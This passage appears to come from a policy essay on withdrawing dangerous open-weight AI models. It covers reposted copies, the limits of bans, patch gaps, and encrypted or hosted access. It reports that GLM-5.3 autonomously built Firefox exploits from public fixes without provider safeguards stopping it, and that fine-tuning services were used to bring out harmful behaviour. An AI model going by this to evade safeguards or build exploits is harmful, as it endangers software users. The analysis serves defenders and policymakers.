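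| A file-sharing network | The website that lists the files, if the authorities can find its owner | The people sharing them |
| A private computer | Owners whom the authorities can identify | Nearly everyone else |

### Three earlier removals

On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on the message board 4chan, and users quickly put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta sent takedown requests. GitHub responded to one of them, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), by taking down a network of 403 linked repositories, because Meta alleged that all or most of them infringed its rights to the same extent. But Meta dated the notice 20 March, more than two weeks after the leak, and it did not stop people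 from sharing the files directly.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and then put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority adds that a link to several more copies appeared in the model's Discord group.

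The cloud company OctoAI had also copied it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that the company was still offering the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" after Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI chose that name because it planned to keep replacing the model with better ones of the same type, but anyone searching for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

Google's withdrawal of Gemma in 2025 was narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented news stories about her, and on 31 October Google said it would remove the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. VentureBeat's *Developers beware Google's Gemma model controversy exposes model lifecycle* notes that Gemma remained available through Google's programming interface. The weights also stayed up for download, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*,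 so nobody needed to repost them. The removal mainly affected people who wanted to chat with the model in a browser. Google intended this, because it did not want non-developers using Gemma that way.

None of these companies had evidence that its model could help someone carry out a serious attack. If a developer had such evidence, websites and cloud companies might cooperate more, and users might repost less. The cases do show that a few hours is long enough for people to copy a model they find interesting.

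### How likely a copy is to come back

If *n* people hold the weights and each independently has a chance *p* of reposting them, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each independently has a 0.5% chance of reposting it after a removal, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. With 20 people the chance is only 9.5%, so it matters how quickly the weights are withdrawn. It passes 50% at 139 people. To keep it below 10% with 1,000 people, each person's chance of reposting would have to be about one in 9,500 or less. A popular model has many more holders. Even if only 30,000 people have gpt-oss-120b and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of reposting it, the chance that a copy returns is about 95%.

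The assumption of independence matters a lot, because a credible threat of prosecution might deter nearly everyone at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it does, and that otherwise each of the 1,000 people has a 1% chance of reposting. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the probability that a copy returns falls from 99.3% to about 50%.

Reposted copies may not stay online. If people repost a model five times a month, at random times, and websites remove each copy after three days, an average of half a copy is online at any time. At least one copy is online about 39% of the time (1 − e^−0.5). A person who looks once will probably not find the model, but someone who checks every day soon will. On a file-sharing network, there may be nobody to remove the copies.

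In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Many had been used to make sexual images without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the deleted models, or roughly one in ten, on Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save the models and wrote software to upload them in batches. They gave the copies names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them. The advance notice was fair to the people who had made the models, but a developer that suspects its weights are dangerous should stop the downloads before it explains why.

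### What removal still achieves

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to ban those that fail a safety review. Critics reply that only law-abiding American companies would obey, while criminals would download the weights elsewhere. MacCarthy answers that people have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. MacCarthy also argues that a ban would push the model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary firms.

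Most people rely on these companies, but the claim that they "have to" is too strong, since BitTorrent works without them. Even freely posted files are hard to find by default, as GitHub told the NTIA in 2024. Someone with no technical skill who would have typed a question into a convenient website may not join a private archive, wait for approval and work out how to run what they download.

Large models are also harder to store and run. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, more than LibreAGI's whole catalogue (the largest entry is 84.5 gigabytes). Compressed to four bits per weight, it still needs about 250 gigabytes of memory, several times what a desktop graphics card holds. Ordinary memory is cheaper but much slower. Most users would therefore rent hardware. A cloud company can refuse to offer a banned model, but it will have more trouble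 noticing a renamed copy that a customer uploads to a rented machine, unless it inspects what its customers run.

Deterring ordinary firms is a weaker argument for removal, because most of them are not the users people worry about. It may still hinder unskilled attackers indirectly. If firms stop using a model, fewer developers will write tools for it or offer it as a service, and unskilled attackers depend on those tools and services. Defenders who obey the law also lose the model. If GLM-5.2 had been banned, for example, Hugging Face would have needed another model that didn't refuse to help investigate its July break-in.

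MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily be enforced against computers and companies abroad, and proposes cooperation with China. Without that cooperation, a removal order works best when the model is very large and few people have downloaded it, and it mainly hinders unskilled users. It does very little about a small model that has been public for months.

### Warning defenders

A developer that can't take the weights back can warn the people attackers might target. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments before publishing its weights. A developer that discovers the danger only after release can still tell software makers what the model can do and which flaws it finds in their products.

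Defenders have little time to prepare. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest hosted models before attackers can download something similar. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", so the head start that Project Glasswing gave defenders against models that capable is over.

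A warning helps only people who receive it and can act on it. Attackers also learn from it which weights are worth finding. A developer can limit what attackers learn by sending the details privately to software makers and saying little in public, but a small firm it has no contact with would then hear nothing.

### Patching before attackers can use the patch

A security fix can help attackers. Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships the new version to users. Mozilla describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, but someone who recognises one as a security fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet. The time between publishing a fix and delivering it is called the patch gap. Exploiting it used to take considerable expertise.

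In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could, on its own, build the file-stealing web page that Lambert discussed. They gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model then chose the flaws and combined them into an attack without help.

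GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so a first-time attacker might spend well over $1,000.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues call this weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They name Kimi K3.1 Pro as a possible stronger model, based on early benchmark results. Moonshot had said it limited that model's cyber training, but if they are right, the limits did not make it weaker at cyberattacks than GLM-5.3.

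Both browsers now ship updates every week. Suppose every fix goes out in the next update, fixes become public at random times, updates come every *T* days and an attacker needs *a* days to build an exploit. The average time an attacker can use each fix before the update is then

(*T* − *a*)² ÷ 2*T*

With weekly updates and an attacker who needs two days, the exposure is about 1.8 days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, it rises to three days, which daily updates would reduce to three hours. These figures exclude the time users take to install an update, which adds to the exposure on any schedule.

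Ament and colleagues also advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine them. Keeping fixes private is awkward for open-source projects, whose contributors review each other's changes in public. It also may not work for long, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from finished Windows updates, even though the Windows source code is not public.

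Faster updates would not have stopped every attack in the study. The attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with one that nobody had disclosed. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

### Safer successors

AISI suggests replacing a dangerous model with a safer version. This works for people who want the best available model and don't care about its hacking ability, because they will switch if the new one is better at their work. An attacker will keep the old one, and may prefer it because the new one is safer.

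Still, an old model should become less useful for finding software flaws. Defenders can run it, and stronger models, on the same software and fix what they find. After a year, many of the flaws the old model could have found may be fixed in software that people keep up to date. Its advice on biology doesn't lose value in this way, because nobody can patch a virus as they would software. Releasing a safer successor is therefore a better remedy when the danger is hacking than when it is biological weapons.

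### Access that a developer can still revoke

A developer can avoid the problem by giving people much of what they want from open weights without releasing the weights. For example, it can offer hosted fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines suggests, and it can limit that service to vetted researchers.

Hosted fine-tuning does not prevent misuse. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which people used such services to bring out harmful behaviour, and the NTIA noted the same weakness in 2024. The developer can at least see the training data, test the altered model before the customer uses it, and cut the customer off, but these powers are of little use unless it notices what customers are doing. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai, to build their Firefox attacks, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. They had presented the work as a security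 exercise, but otherwise it was indistinguishable from a real attack.

Encrypted weights are a possible compromise for customers who need a model on their own premises. They run only on chips with a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. Once the chip proves to the developer's server that it is running approved software, the server sends it a decryption key. If the key expires every day, the developer can end access within a day by not sending another.

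This gives up part of what makes open weights useful. Researchers can't freely examine or change the model, the machine running it has to contact the developer regularly, and customers lose the model if the developer goes out of business or changes its mind. The encryption also has to withstand customers who own the machine and can take it apart. If one of them extracts the unencrypted weights, that copy can spread like any other. If each customer has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with 50 customers and 63% with 1,000. A developer that relies on encryption therefore needs to choose its customers carefully and keep their number small.
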